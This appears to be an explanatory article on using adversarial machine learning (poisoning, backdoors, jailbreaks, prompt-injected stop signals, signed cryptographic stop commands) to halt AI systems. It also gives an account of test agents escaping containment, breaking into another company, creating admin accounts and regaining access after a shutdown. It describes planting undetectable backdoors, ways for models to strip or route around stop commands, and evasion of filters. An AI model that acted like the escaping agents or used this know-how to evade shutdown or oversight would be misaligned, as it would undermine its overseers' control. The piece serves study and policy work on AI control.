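# Adversarial machine learning as a means of controlling advanced AI systems

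## What is adversarial machine learning, and how could it control an AI system?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how people can deliberately make machine-learning models fail, and how to defend against this. For example, stickers on a road sign can make a vision system misread it, and text on a web page can hijack a software assistant. Researchers were fooling spam filters by 2004, and in 2006 a group corrupted the data from which a security program learned to recognise computer worms. The field grew after 2013, when two groups independently found a way to calculate small changes to an input that make neural networks fail. More than 11,000 papers on the subject appeared between 2021 and July 2024, according to Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues' *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

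Nearly all of that work treats the failures as a danger, but a smaller line of thought treats them as a possible means of control. Anyone who has an input that makes a model fail has some power over that model, and a developer, a regulator or a website owner might use that power to restrict or stop an AI system. Judging the idea requires some knowledge of what the failures are and who can cause them.

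### How a model computes, and how an input can defeat it

A neural network is a long calculation. Its input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image or numbers that represent the words and word-pieces ("tokens") of a text. The network multiplies these numbers by other numbers called weights, adds up the results, passes the sums through simple functions and repeats the process layer after layer. An image classifier ends with a score for each category. A language model ends with a probability for every token that might come next. It writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and running the calculation again. Large models have billions of weights, and nobody chooses them by hand.

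Training sets the model's weights, which start out arbitrary, using many examples with known answers. A formula called the loss measures how wrong each output is as a single number. In a language model, the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next. The gradient, computed with calculus, shows which way to change each weight slightly to lower the loss. The training program adjusts all the weights a little in those directions, then repeats the process with more examples.

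An attacker can run the same calculation with the roles exchanged, keeping the weights fixed and moving the input in the direction that raises the loss. The result is an adversarial example: an input altered, often slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the attacker's problem in one line, as a search for the change δ that achieves

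$$\max_{\delta \in S} \; L(\theta,\, x + \delta,\, y)$$

Here x is the original input, y its correct answer, θ the weights and L the loss. S is the set of changes the attacker may make, such as all those that don't change any pixel's value by more than a small amount ε. Without this limit, the attacker could swap the picture for a different one. Mądry and colleagues put this search inside the training problem, so that training lowers the loss on the worst permitted version of each example. This gave partial protection. Under the strongest attacks they tried, their best models classified more than 89% of handwritten digits correctly, but only 46% of small colour photographs.

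Tiny changes to a model's inputs can add up to reverse its output, as a simple example shows. Suppose a model multiplies each of 1,000 inputs by a weight and adds up the results, with a total above zero meaning "permit" and a total below zero meaning "refuse". Every weight is either 0.1 or −0.1. For a certain input the total is 0.6, so the model permits. Changing each of the 1,000 inputs by 0.01, down where the weight is positive and up where it is negative, lowers the total by 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 per input. Together, the changes lower the total by 1.0, from 0.6 to −0.4, and the output becomes "refuse". Changes of the same size in random directions would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the total by about 0.03.

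*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave the general rule that with n inputs, an average weight of size m and a limit of ε on the change to each input, the score moves by ε × m × n. The change in the score therefore grows with the number of inputs even though the change to each input stays the same size, and even a modest photograph has more than a hundred thousand inputs. The researchers turned the rule into a quick attack on real networks, which computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. In a well-known demonstration, they moved each pixel by about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record, and GoogLeNet, then among the best image classifiers, labelled a panda as a gibbon with high confidence.

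Small linear effects may not explain why deep networks are vulnerable. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* assumes that networks behave almost linearly near a given input, but *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reported that networks were markedly less linear in the direction of the attack than in random directions. The attack works whether or not the linear explanation is right. The worked example proves that many small changes can add up, but it can't be relied on to explain everything that goes wrong inside a large model.

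Text complicates this because a word can't be changed by a small numerical amount such as 0.01. People who attack language models instead swap tokens and search among the variants, or write something persuasive. They seldom need the change to be small.

### The main kinds of attack

An attacker's options depend heavily on what they can see of the model. An attacker with white-box access can see the model's weights and compute gradients directly, while one with black-box access sees only inputs and outputs and has to find weak points by trial. (Vassilev and colleagues define white-box access more broadly, to include the training data, and allow for grey-box cases in between.) Withholding the weights gives only limited protection. Against image classifiers, the better black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Attacks developed on a model whose weights are available also often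 work on models whose weights are not. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and change, are convenient for developing such attacks.

Adversarial examples target a model that is already in use, and NIST calls this kind of attack evasion. Data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker places chosen material in a model's training data to change what the model learns. Developers of large models gather more text and images from across the web than they can inspect. Vassilev and colleagues describe one fairly cheap way to poison this data. Publishers often distribute a training set as a list of web addresses, so an attacker can buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. Some poisoning makes a model worse overall. In 2008, researchers wrote fake spam full of words from legitimate email, and the filter that learned from it began to block legitimate messages. Other poisoning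 changes only the model's responses to a few chosen inputs, which makes it far harder to notice.

A backdoor is behaviour hidden in a model that appears only when a particular trigger is in the input. The first one planted by poisoning, in 2017, used a small patch added to some training images, after which the classifier put any picture bearing the patch into the category the attacker had chosen. For language models the trigger can be a phrase. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and mixed in documents that began as ordinary text, then contained a trigger, then broke into random gibberish. With 250 such documents the backdoor took hold at every size; with 100 it did not. For the largest model, 250 documents came to 0.00016% of the training text.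 The finished models wrote normally until the trigger appeared and produced nonsense after it. A security engineer would call that a denial of service. It is also a crude off switch, since a model that emits gibberish cannot carry out a plan. (Thirteen billion parameters is small beside the leading models of 2026, so the constant number may or may not hold for them.)

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Vassilev and colleagues trace most hand-written jailbreaks to two causes. In some, the attacker sets one trained behavior against another, for example by asking the model to play a character so that following instructions conflicts with refusing. In others, the request comes in a form that the model can understand but its safety training never covered, such as a cipher or a little-used language. Attackers can automate the work by having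 one model write prompts and another grade the results. Separate input filters can also fail. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *AI #156 Part 2*, quotes a report of an automated attack that beat the filters of two leading developers using only feedback on whether each attempt had got through.

Prompt injection means placing instructions in material a model reads, such as a web page, which the model then follows. The attacker is usually a third party, and the user is often the victim. The underlying flaw is that a language model receives its instructions and its data as a single run of text. This matters most for agents, which are models that act in steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to have 13 models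 from late 2025 take a harmful action and, in most scenarios, hide it from the user. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts. The contestants could read the whole conversation before writing their attack, which real attackers seldom can, so the organisers treat the figures as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

Vassilev and colleagues include in the NIST taxonomy attacks that disable part of a chatbot's service by injecting an instruction not to use some tool, such as web search. They class these as attacks on availability, meaning attempts to keep a system from serving its users. These attacks are the closest thing in the taxonomy to a way of stopping an agent from outside.

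### A weakness is also a handle

A kill switch is any means of rapidly halting a running AI system, from cutting power to sending it a signal. In NIST's terms, a kill switch made from adversarial methods is an availability attack carried out by someone with a good reason. *Adverse training AI models* (2023), an unsigned blog post, raised the possibility that adversarial attacks could supply a "self-destruct button" for AI, and added that the same methods might be used for control or cyber-attack. The post does not distinguish adding noise to an input, which spoils one answer, from poisoning training data, which alters the model itself. These attacks require different kinds of access, which different people have.

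Safety researchers have mostly drawn a more pessimistic conclusion from the same facts. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), published by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, argued that a moderately resourced adversary could exploit every system of the day that did a non-trivial task. Many plans for making an advanced model safe use other models to train or check it, and FAR.AI worried mainly that the advanced model might learn to exploit those models. It was much less worried about weaknesses in the advanced model itself. The two views are compatible, but they conflict in practice because anyone who wants to control an advanced model through its vulnerabilities would want it to stay vulnerable while its overseers become robust, and the same research tends to make both more robust.

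An attack might become a means of control in four ways. One is the stop command, a trigger planted in a model in advance so that anyone who knows it can halt the model. This is a backdoor used for protection. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, an October 2025 talk, the computer scientist Aaronson imagined a version hidden so well that the model could not find it by inspecting its own weights. Planting a stop command requires control of the training data or the weights, so the developer is the natural user. A regulator could require a stop command, and a state could demand a copy of the trigger, but neither could install the command without the developer's help. Someone who modifies an open-weight model could also plant one, but only in their own copy.

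A stop signal needs no such help. It is text or other input placed where an agent will read it, meant to halt the agent without access to its weights. This makes it a defensive use of prompt injection. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2025), which introduces a benchmark called KILLBENCH for testing such signals, distinguishes an internal kill switch, which changes the agent or the software running it, from an external one, which acts only through the agent's input. The paper's intended user is a website operator, who already controls what the page contains and can add a signal to the terms of use or to a collapsed section that human visitors never open. Such a signal is most appealing when the agent belongs to a criminal or when nobody knows whose it is. A regulator or a state could also place signals on its own sites, or recommend them to others, without the cooperation of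 the company that trained the model.

Interference with training happens before there is a system to halt, and aims to prevent a model from acquiring some ability or to make the attempt expensive. Artists already have free tools that alter their images so that a model trained on them learns the wrong thing. The tools are meant to protect copyright, but Vassilev and colleagues point out that malicious people can use them too. A developer might try a related approach, releasing an open-weight model in a form that makes retraining it for forbidden purposes fail. A state might also try to poison the data of a rival's project, which would be sabotage whatever its motive.

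The remaining route is to use attacks as tests. A tester shows that an attack works on a model, and people with authority restrict the model in response. The developer might hold back a release or take away a tool, or a regulator might set a condition. These restrictions, rather than the attack, control the deployed system. Governments already take part in such testing. The UK AI Security Institute helped design the contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran, and the organisers gave their full data to the institute and its American counterpart, CAISI. Vassilev and colleagues think such evaluations can inform decisions about how far to trust a model and what to let it do, but they warn that tests can miss weaknesses that attackers with more time, money or luck would find. A failure therefore gives testers more information than a pass.

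### What a mechanism of control must achieve

It is easy to show that an attack sometimes works, but much harder to show that anyone could rely on it. An attacker can fail 19 times and succeed on the 20th, but a person trying to stop a dangerous agent may get only one attempt. The 8.5% success rate in the prompt-injection contest is alarming as a measure of insecurity, but it is far too low for an off switch. That figure is an average over all attempts, including clumsy ones, so the best attacks did much better. A usable mechanism has to achieve four things: delivery, compliance, selectivity and durability.

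Delivery is whether the stop command or signal reaches the system. An agent may never open the page that holds the signal. It may also convert the page into a form that drops the relevant part, or cut the text short to save space. A stop command may also fail to arrive if thieves have copied the model onto their own machines, where it need not accept messages from its developer.

Compliance is whether the system stops once it has received the command or signal. Lee and colleagues separate this from delivery, because we can't know whether an agent that never saw a signal would have obeyed it. Their tests ensure that the agent sees the signal, so they measure only compliance. In real-world use, the share of agents that stop is the delivery rate multiplied by the compliance rate. If a signal reached 60% of harmful agents and half of those obeyed it, 30% would stop.

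Selectivity is whether the mechanism stops harmful activity and leaves legitimate activity alone. A signal that halts every agent that reads it would achieve perfect compliance but also block people's ordinary assistants, and none of the signals Lee and colleagues tested spared harmless agents. Planted triggers can be more precise. In a separate experiment, Souly and colleagues built a backdoor that switched a model from English to German, and found that similar-looking triggers did not activate it. This precision prevents accidental activation, but it doesn't stop someone who learns the real trigger from using it to halt a hospital's system, so the selectivity of a stop command depends largely on who knows the trigger.

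Durability is whether the mechanism still works after retraining, filtering or attempts to remove it. The evidence on backdoors is mixed. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which backdoors survived both later fine-tuning and additional safety training. When Souly and colleagues kept training their language-switching model on clean data, the backdoor slowly weakened. The speed varied with how they had mixed in the poisoned data, but they had too few cases to say why. Aaronson adds that a backdoor nobody can detect may still be removable. A model could run inside a program that blocks anything resembling a shutdown command, or could train a successor that lacks the backdoor. Good security can also make stop signals fail. Developers train their models to disregard instructions found in untrusted text, because criminals put them there, and a model that has learned this well will also disregard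 a website's stop signal.

These terms apply most directly to stop commands and stop signals, but the other routes have similar requirements. Poisoned data has to get past the developer's filters and spoil the forbidden use without spoiling the permitted ones. A test result has to reach someone with the power to restrict the model, and the developer has to obey the restriction. Test results also go out of date as attackers find new methods and developers release new models, so Gray Swan, the security company behind the prompt-injection contest, has kept repeating the contest, most recently in August 2026 according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

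## When is switching off the computers not enough?

A model can't run on a computer that has no power, so anyone who wants to halt an AI system with a planted trigger, or with text on a web page, has to explain why the owner of the computers can't just turn them off. If the owner can, that is nearly always the better method, since it is certain to stop the model whatever the model has learned. It is still hard to carry out, because someone has to find the right machines, and then find a person who controls them and is willing to turn them off.

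### Who holds the ordinary switches

Refineries and chemical plants have long had safety systems that halt a process when conditions become hazardous. *AI Kill Switches*, a guide for policymakers by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, treats those systems as a precedent for AI. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published the guide in November 2026. It sorts kill switches by level, from the hardware and buildings that a system runs on to the software and communications through which it acts. Each level has one or more "intervention owners", who have technical control of the switch and can carry out an order to use it, and who need not include the company that made the model.

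An AI company often rents its computers, so a data-centre operator controls the power and can disconnect a single chip or the whole building. A network operator can block one internet address or many. The company that offers the model to customers can close one account or withdraw the model from everyone. Another company may supply the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its commands.

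Every level offers both narrow and blunt measures, and the blunt ones also disrupt systems unrelated to the incident. Cutting power to a data centre, for example, stops any hospital or bank programs running there. Feldgoise and colleagues want officials to choose measures that suit the incident. Against a criminal who uses a commercial model, they suggest blocking the person's internet address, restricting access to the model, blocking the harness or disconnecting chips. An agent that has left its contained environment without its operator's knowledge may require several broader measures at once, and more coordination between the people who control them.

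Before anyone can give a sensible order, someone has to work out where the incident is coming from, which mechanism would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that mechanism and how to reach them. Afterwards someone has to check that it worked. None of this requires new technology, but it can take a long time, as OpenAI and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face discovered in July 2026.

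### How two companies stopped the July 2026 intrusion

While OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, the agents left their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find material that would help them with their assigned tasks. An unreleased research model did most of this, with some involvement by GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the agents entered its production systems on Saturday 11 July, and it cut off their access on Monday 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the detection to a system that uses a language model to separate security signals from everyday noise. Staff then closed the flaws the intruder had used, rebuilt the affected machines and revoked the stolen credentials. They also changed their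 alerts so that a serious signal would reach a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that the weekend had delayed their response.

When Hugging Face published its account on 16 July, it did not know which model had attacked it, or even whether the intruder had used a jailbroken commercial model or an open-weight one, so it had nobody to ask for a shutdown. It could only lock the agents out of its own systems, and OpenAI's tests went on for another week.

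OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives the dates on the other side.

| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to agents probing its research network. On-call staff advise that the test need not stop. |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI takes a compromised internal service offline and revokes the agents' credentials. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests. |
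| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet. |
| 11–13 July | Agents operate inside Hugging Face's systems. |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flags unusual account activity inside OpenAI. |
| 20 July | OpenAI stops the tests and finds evidence that connects its agents to Hugging Face. |
| 23 July | Staff report that they have shut down all work involving the research model's family, and have locked down its weights. |
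| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model and its derivatives. |
| 29 July | OpenAI has found one more saved version from the same family and shuts it down. |

The responders used ordinary measures that did not depend on how a model would respond to a command. In the first hours of 20 July, they terminated six software environments that the models had created, deleted 22 administrator accounts that the models had set up, and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used to pass messages. They then blocked the test from running and denied outside network access to every job in that research environment.

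OpenAI stopped the tests about a day after the alert of 19 July, but this was 12 days after the agents first used the internet that month and 23 days after the June alert. The company concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. A stop command planted in the research model would probably not have helped, since the staff who advised against stopping the test in June would have had no reason to use it.

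Two details suggest that a shutdown takes more than a single act. On 19 July, agents running a different model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access, so halting one model had not undone its work. A company also can't switch off all its copies if it has lost track of some. OpenAI controlled the weights and the computers, but it took nine days after stopping the tests to find the last running version.

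A stop signal would have been more useful to Hugging Face. The company had no access to the model and didn't know who ran it, but the agents were reading data on its platform, where it could have placed the signal. The agents might not have obeyed, because OpenAI had trained the research model to be unusually persistent.

### Systems that nobody can or will switch off

In July, the agents had an owner who controlled the computers, learned what had happened and was willing to act. Ordinary shutdown gets much harder when any of these conditions is missing.

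The clearest case is when a model's weights are stolen. The weights are files, so a thief who copies them can run the model elsewhere. The developer can close its own service and cancel every account, but this doesn't affect the copy, which runs on computers the thief controls. If the police or a cloud company can find those computers, they may be able to cut the power, but the thief may have made more copies by then.

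Developers of open-weight models deliberately give up the ability to switch them off, because they can stop distributing the file but can't recall the copies. For example, during Hugging Face's investigation, its staff first tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on Hugging Face's own servers, where no provider's filter applied. An attacker can avoid those filters in the same way by running such a model on private machines.

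Agents may also run on computers that belong to uninvolved people. An operator might rent computers under several names or break into them. Each owner could turn off their machine but may not know the agent is there. Some operators, such as a criminal gang or a government using an agent against a rival, know what their agent is doing and want it to continue. An order to shut it down has little force if whoever gives the order cannot enforce it against the operator.

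*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four sessions of a planning exercise at RAND, an American policy research organisation, in which participants played the US president's senior security advisers during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The players favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI acting alone, so they wanted quick attribution above all. Many thought current capabilities were insufficient. They thought an effective response to a rogue AI might be nearly impossible because the agents had spread so widely in the scenario. These judgements concern an invented scenario, but the need for attribution also arose in practice in July, when Hugging Face could not identify its intruder.

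Adversarial methods could help in these cases. A thief who copies the weights also copies any stop command built into them, and neither a stop command nor a stop signal needs the cooperation of whoever controls the machines. But both are less certain to work than a power switch, because they depend on the model responding in the right way.

### RAND's three last resorts

If adversarial methods look unreliable, the alternatives deserve the same scrutiny. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines the worst case, in which an AI has spread around the world or is about to, and threatens humanity or the survival of the US government. It considers three measures that might work globally and that the United States might be able to carry out alone at short notice. It leaves out local measures such as cutting power to a data centre, though Vermeer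 thinks they would probably be better wherever the targets are known.

The most violent of the three is to detonate nuclear warheads in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. At full strength the pulse reaches 50,000 volts per metre, enough to induce 500 volts in an antenna one centimetre long. Buildings weaken it, however. Metal siding without windows reduces the field tenfold, and large data centres may be among the better-shielded buildings. A single detonation produces a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. A tenth of the world's land is about 15 million square kilometres, so covering that much would take

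$$\frac{15{,}000{,}000}{100{,}000} = 150 \text{ detonations,}$$

with pauses between them while the atmosphere recovered. Nobody can find out how much equipment would fail without setting off a real pulse. The attack would probably cripple the power grids that people need in order to fight back, while the AI might restore itself from backups. Other nuclear powers could also mistake it for a first strike and retaliate.

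Shutting down the internet would aim to stop an AI from copying itself further and coordinating its copies. Vermeer looks at several ways to do it, and each has a gap:

- Networks constantly tell one another which addresses they can reach. If nearly all of the largest providers withdrew those announcements together, most of the internet would become unreachable. But most of these providers are probably outside the United States, and Washington would need control of almost all of them at once.
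- The directory that turns website names into numerical addresses looks like an easier target, since nine of the 12 organisations that run its central servers have their headquarters in the United States. Other computers keep copies of its records, though, and most lookups would go on working for about a day. An AI could also use the numerical addresses directly.
- Crews could disconnect cables and the exchange points where networks meet. Disabling the busiest 10 to 20 exchange points and some key groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic. But the world has more than 1,000 exchange points, and private links and satellites would remain.

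Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to remove it from every infected machine and organise that work without the internet.

The third measure is to use other software against the rogue AI. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves across computers and use up the processing power that the AI needs. A "hunter/killer AI" would find and delete copies of the rogue AI. Vermeer doubts that a hunter could be both capable enough to win and restricted enough to stay under human control. It would have more computing power, though, because its makers could give it whole data centres while the rogue AI had to take whatever machines it could find. He considers these tools more likely to work than the other two measures, but they don't exist yet.

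Ideally, the vermin would have a kill switch so that people could remove them after the crisis. Vermeer treats this as optional, partly because the rogue AI might discover the switch and use it against the vermin. A stop command planted in any other model carries the same risk.

Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable, and that governments should focus on prevention and on planning with other countries before a crisis. Much of this depends on his assumption that the AI is highly capable. For example, several of the objections to an internet shutdown apply only if the AI is clever enough to get round it. Less capable agents might not be, but governments would be unlikely to cut off the internet to stop them. Many incidents would be less severe than Vermeer's catastrophe, too small to justify extreme measures but too widely scattered to stop with a single power switch.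 A modestly reliable stop signal would be most useful in these incidents.

### What the law asks for

Legislators have concentrated on companies that already control their systems. The most detailed American proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the intrusion, although the text dates from 13 July. It would have the Department of Homeland Security require large AI companies to maintain the technical ability to stop running a model, cut off users' access to it, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The department would also have to consider graduated steps, in which a company might first slow a model, disable one of its capabilities or move customers to an earlier version.

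The duty would apply to companies that earned at least $500 million in the previous year from a system that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, and that offer the system to others through a hosted service or something similar. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order proportionate action, up to a full shutdown, but would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence. Serious incidents include loss of control, interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, and unintended conduct that kills ten people or does $100 million of damage.

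The company would have to preserve the weights, warn users as far as practicable and confirm that it had carried out the order, which the department would verify. It could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and could go to a federal appeals court within 60 days, but the request to the Secretary would not suspend the order. Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

The definitions would leave out most of the difficult cases. They would not cover a thief with stolen weights, who does not have a company with $500 million in revenue, and they may not cover a developer that only publishes weights for download, since that may not count as offering a hosted service. The July intrusion may not fit either, because OpenAI had not offered the research model to anyone outside the company and the bill excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing". A lawyer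 could argue that the test ended when the agents left the controlled environment. The department could also widen some definitions by rule, and the bill requires it to consider how companies make their weights available.

The bill does not specify where in a system the shutdown capability must be, so a stop command inside the model might help a company comply, for example by disabling a capability under the graduated scheme. But it would be a poor fit for the main duties, which include stopping inference (the bill's term for running a trained model) and closing customers' accounts. A model that produces gibberish after reading a trigger is still running, and a trigger can't close an account. A company would need ordinary controls for both tasks, and would then have little legal reason to plant a trigger as well. The bill mentions adversarial methods only as a way to test systems for weaknesses.

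Congress has not passed the bill. In an interview on 6 August, Congressman Ted Lieu argued for passing it by the end of the year because "advanced closed-weight models" were already hacking other companies (*‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). Feldgoise and colleagues still listed it as a proposal in mid-November, along with Senate bill 5417 and a House bill from Representative Kean. Lieu's bill will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

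In September the Republican senator John Kennedy sought unanimous consent to advance his AI Emergency Button Act, but the Senate blocked it, as The Express Tribune reported in *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). A single objection can defeat such a request, so the result is weak evidence of how a vote would go. Lawmakers also disagree about who should be able to order a shutdown, and on what grounds. The government has other ways to restrict a model. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to temporarily block access to new Anthropic models, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

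California is at an earlier stage and has no rule yet that a switch inside a model could satisfy or break. Governor Gavin Newsom's executive order of 18 September 2026 revived parts of a bill that he had vetoed in 2024 (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). In the order, Newsom asks experts to consider a shutoff but does not require one (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*). Five days later, he named four advisers. The ideas before them include placing independent assessors inside AI companies and making those companies develop an emergency shutoff for their most advanced models (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*).

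Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure, to design them so that human overseers can halt them in a safe state with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". Article 15 requires the same systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to change their behaviour by exploiting their weaknesses. It lists data poisoning and adversarial examples among the attacks that providers must address.

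A provider can meet both articles with a switch outside the model, such as a control that disconnects the model from the equipment it runs. Putting the switch inside the model creates a tension between the articles, because the provider would be planting the kind of hidden trigger that Article 15 requires it to guard against. A tool that finds and removes backdoors also can't distinguish a trigger planted for safety from a malicious one. The word "unauthorised" offers a partial defence, since the provider authorised its own trigger, but that defence weakens if the trigger leaks. A model that responds to the trigger with gibberish may also fail the requirement to stop in a safe state. A program that controls a water supply should leave the valves in a safe position when it stops, and a model producing nonsense can't be relied on to do that.

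The conflict is sharper for stop signals. To the provider, a website owner who uses hidden text to halt someone else's agent is an unauthorised third party exploiting a weakness, so a high-risk system that meets Article 15 should ignore the text. Criminals won't comply with the Act, but many will build their agents on models from companies that do.

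## Can a secret stop command be built into a model?

A thief who copies a model's weights also copies any stop command built into them, but can then search for the command and try to remove it. In his October 2025 talk, Aaronson imagined a hidden shutdown phrase meant to prevent this, because finding it in the weights would take an astronomically long time.

Aaronson had described the idea more fully in a 2023 interview with Filan, who hosts the podcast AXRP. People who worry about advanced AI have long objected that a clever enough system would foresee an ordinary off switch and disable it, copy itself elsewhere or talk people out of using it. Aaronson thought cryptography might add something to this argument. The model would enter a safe mode when it read a secret input, which would be too bizarre to come up in normal use. Anyone who wanted to remove the command, whether a company that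 had obtained the weights or the AI itself, might have to solve a mathematical problem that nobody knows how to solve in a reasonable time.

The obvious way to build such a command is to have the model compare each input with a stored phrase. Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) explain in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* that a simple password like this fails because anyone who can read the model can find the phrase, and it works for anyone who learns it. Websites partly solve this problem by storing only a scrambled version of each password that is easy to compute and hard to reverse. Scrambling the stop phrase would protect it from someone reading the weights until the developer first used it. After that, whoever was running the model would have the phrase in their logs and could use it to halt every other copy.

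### Signed stop orders

Digital signatures solve the problem of reuse. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) showed how to build them into a model, although it was describing an attack. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The company secretly adds a backdoor that lets it reverse any decision by changing a few details of the application, such as the last digits of the sum requested. It then sells this service to applicants.

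A signature scheme uses a private key to sign messages and a linked public key to check whether a signature matches a message. The backdoored model treats one part of every input as a message and another part as a possible signature. A circuit containing the public key runs alongside the ordinary network and checks whether the two match. They almost never do, and the model then outputs the ordinary network's answer. If they do match, the checking circuit sets the output instead.

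A stop order could use the same mechanism. Suppose, with toy numbers, that the public key is the pair 33 and 3, and the private key is 7. (This is the RSA scheme, but almost any signature scheme would do.) To sign stop order number 5, the developer raises 5 to the power of 7 and takes the remainder after dividing by 33:

$$5^7 = 78{,}125 \qquad 78{,}125 \bmod 33 = 14$$

The developer sends the model "stop, order 5, signature 14". The checking circuit needs only the public key. It cubes the signature and takes the remainder:

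$$14^3 = 2{,}744 \qquad 2{,}744 \bmod 33 = 5$$

The answer matches the order number, so the model stops. If someone changes the order number to 6 and keeps the signature, the check still gives 5 and the order fails. To forge order 6, an outsider would have to find a number whose cube leaves a remainder of 6. That is easy with only 33 numbers to try, but real keys have hundreds of digits, and no published method finds the answer in a reasonable time without the private key. (Real schemes also scramble the order before signing it, so that nobody can pick a signature at random and work out which order it happens to fit.)

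Goldwasser and colleagues proved that this works for any model, provided that some calculations are easy to do but hard to reverse, which cryptographers generally believe but have not proved. Without the private key, even someone who can read all the weights can't efficiently find a single input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. Seeing many signed inputs doesn't help anyone sign a new one, a property the researchers call non-replicability, so thousands of people could read order 5 without learning how to sign order 6.

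Anyone who had recorded order 5 could still send it again. They could use it to halt a legitimate copy of the same model, such as one run by a hospital, or to halt the original again after its owners had repaired and restarted it. The usual remedy is to include an expiry date or a serial number in the signed message. The model can then reject an order that has expired, or one whose number isn't higher than the last it obeyed. Nobody can alter the date or the number without invalidating the signature.

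But these remedies depend on information that isn't in the weights. A language model has no clock and gets the date from the software around it. Its weights don't change while it runs, so another program has to store the last serial number. An honest operator can supply both, but a thief could set the clock wrong so that every genuine order looked out of date. To stop a stolen copy, the developer would want an order that never expires, but that order would also work on honest operators' copies, because they have the same weights. The developer could put a different public key in each customer's copy, but would then have many more private keys to keep secret.

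### Hiding the checking circuit

A signature stops people from forging commands, but it doesn't hide the circuit that checks them, and Goldwasser and colleagues didn't try to hide it. They showed that a network only four layers deep can check certain kinds of signature, so the circuit could be a small part of a large model. But it would do exact arithmetic of a kind that ordinary training doesn't produce. A thief who found the circuit could delete it without being able to forge a command.

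The 2022 paper also has a construction that does survive inspection of the weights, for a much simpler kind of model. The model multiplies its input x by many lists of random numbers g, takes the cosine of each result, and adds up the cosines with weights w:

$$h(x) = \operatorname{sign}\left(\sum_i w_i \cos\big(2\pi (g_i \cdot x + b_i)\big)\right)$$

Training sets only the weights w. The lists g and the offsets b are random and stay fixed. A dishonest trainer follows the prescribed method on the prescribed data and cheats only in drawing the random numbers. The trainer chooses a secret key k, then draws each list g so that g · k is very close to a whole number plus a half. Adding k to any input then shifts every cosine by half a turn, plus or minus some full turns, which reverses its sign. For example, cos(2π × 0.1) is 0.81 and cos(2π × 0.6) is −0.81. Every term in the sum changes sign,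 so the total does too, and the model's answer flips from yes to no.

The doctored numbers look like ordinary random numbers in every direction except the secret one, along which they bunch into evenly spaced bands. An inspector who doesn't know the direction has no practical way to find it. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that telling the doctored numbers from clean ones is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers use the same problems to build encryption meant to withstand quantum computers.

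Building such a backdoor takes no special equipment. In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built one with two standard numerical Python packages. They found no difference between backdoored and clean models in statistical tests, but this is much weaker evidence than the proof, since a better test might find one. Their implementation also approximates the required random numbers by default.

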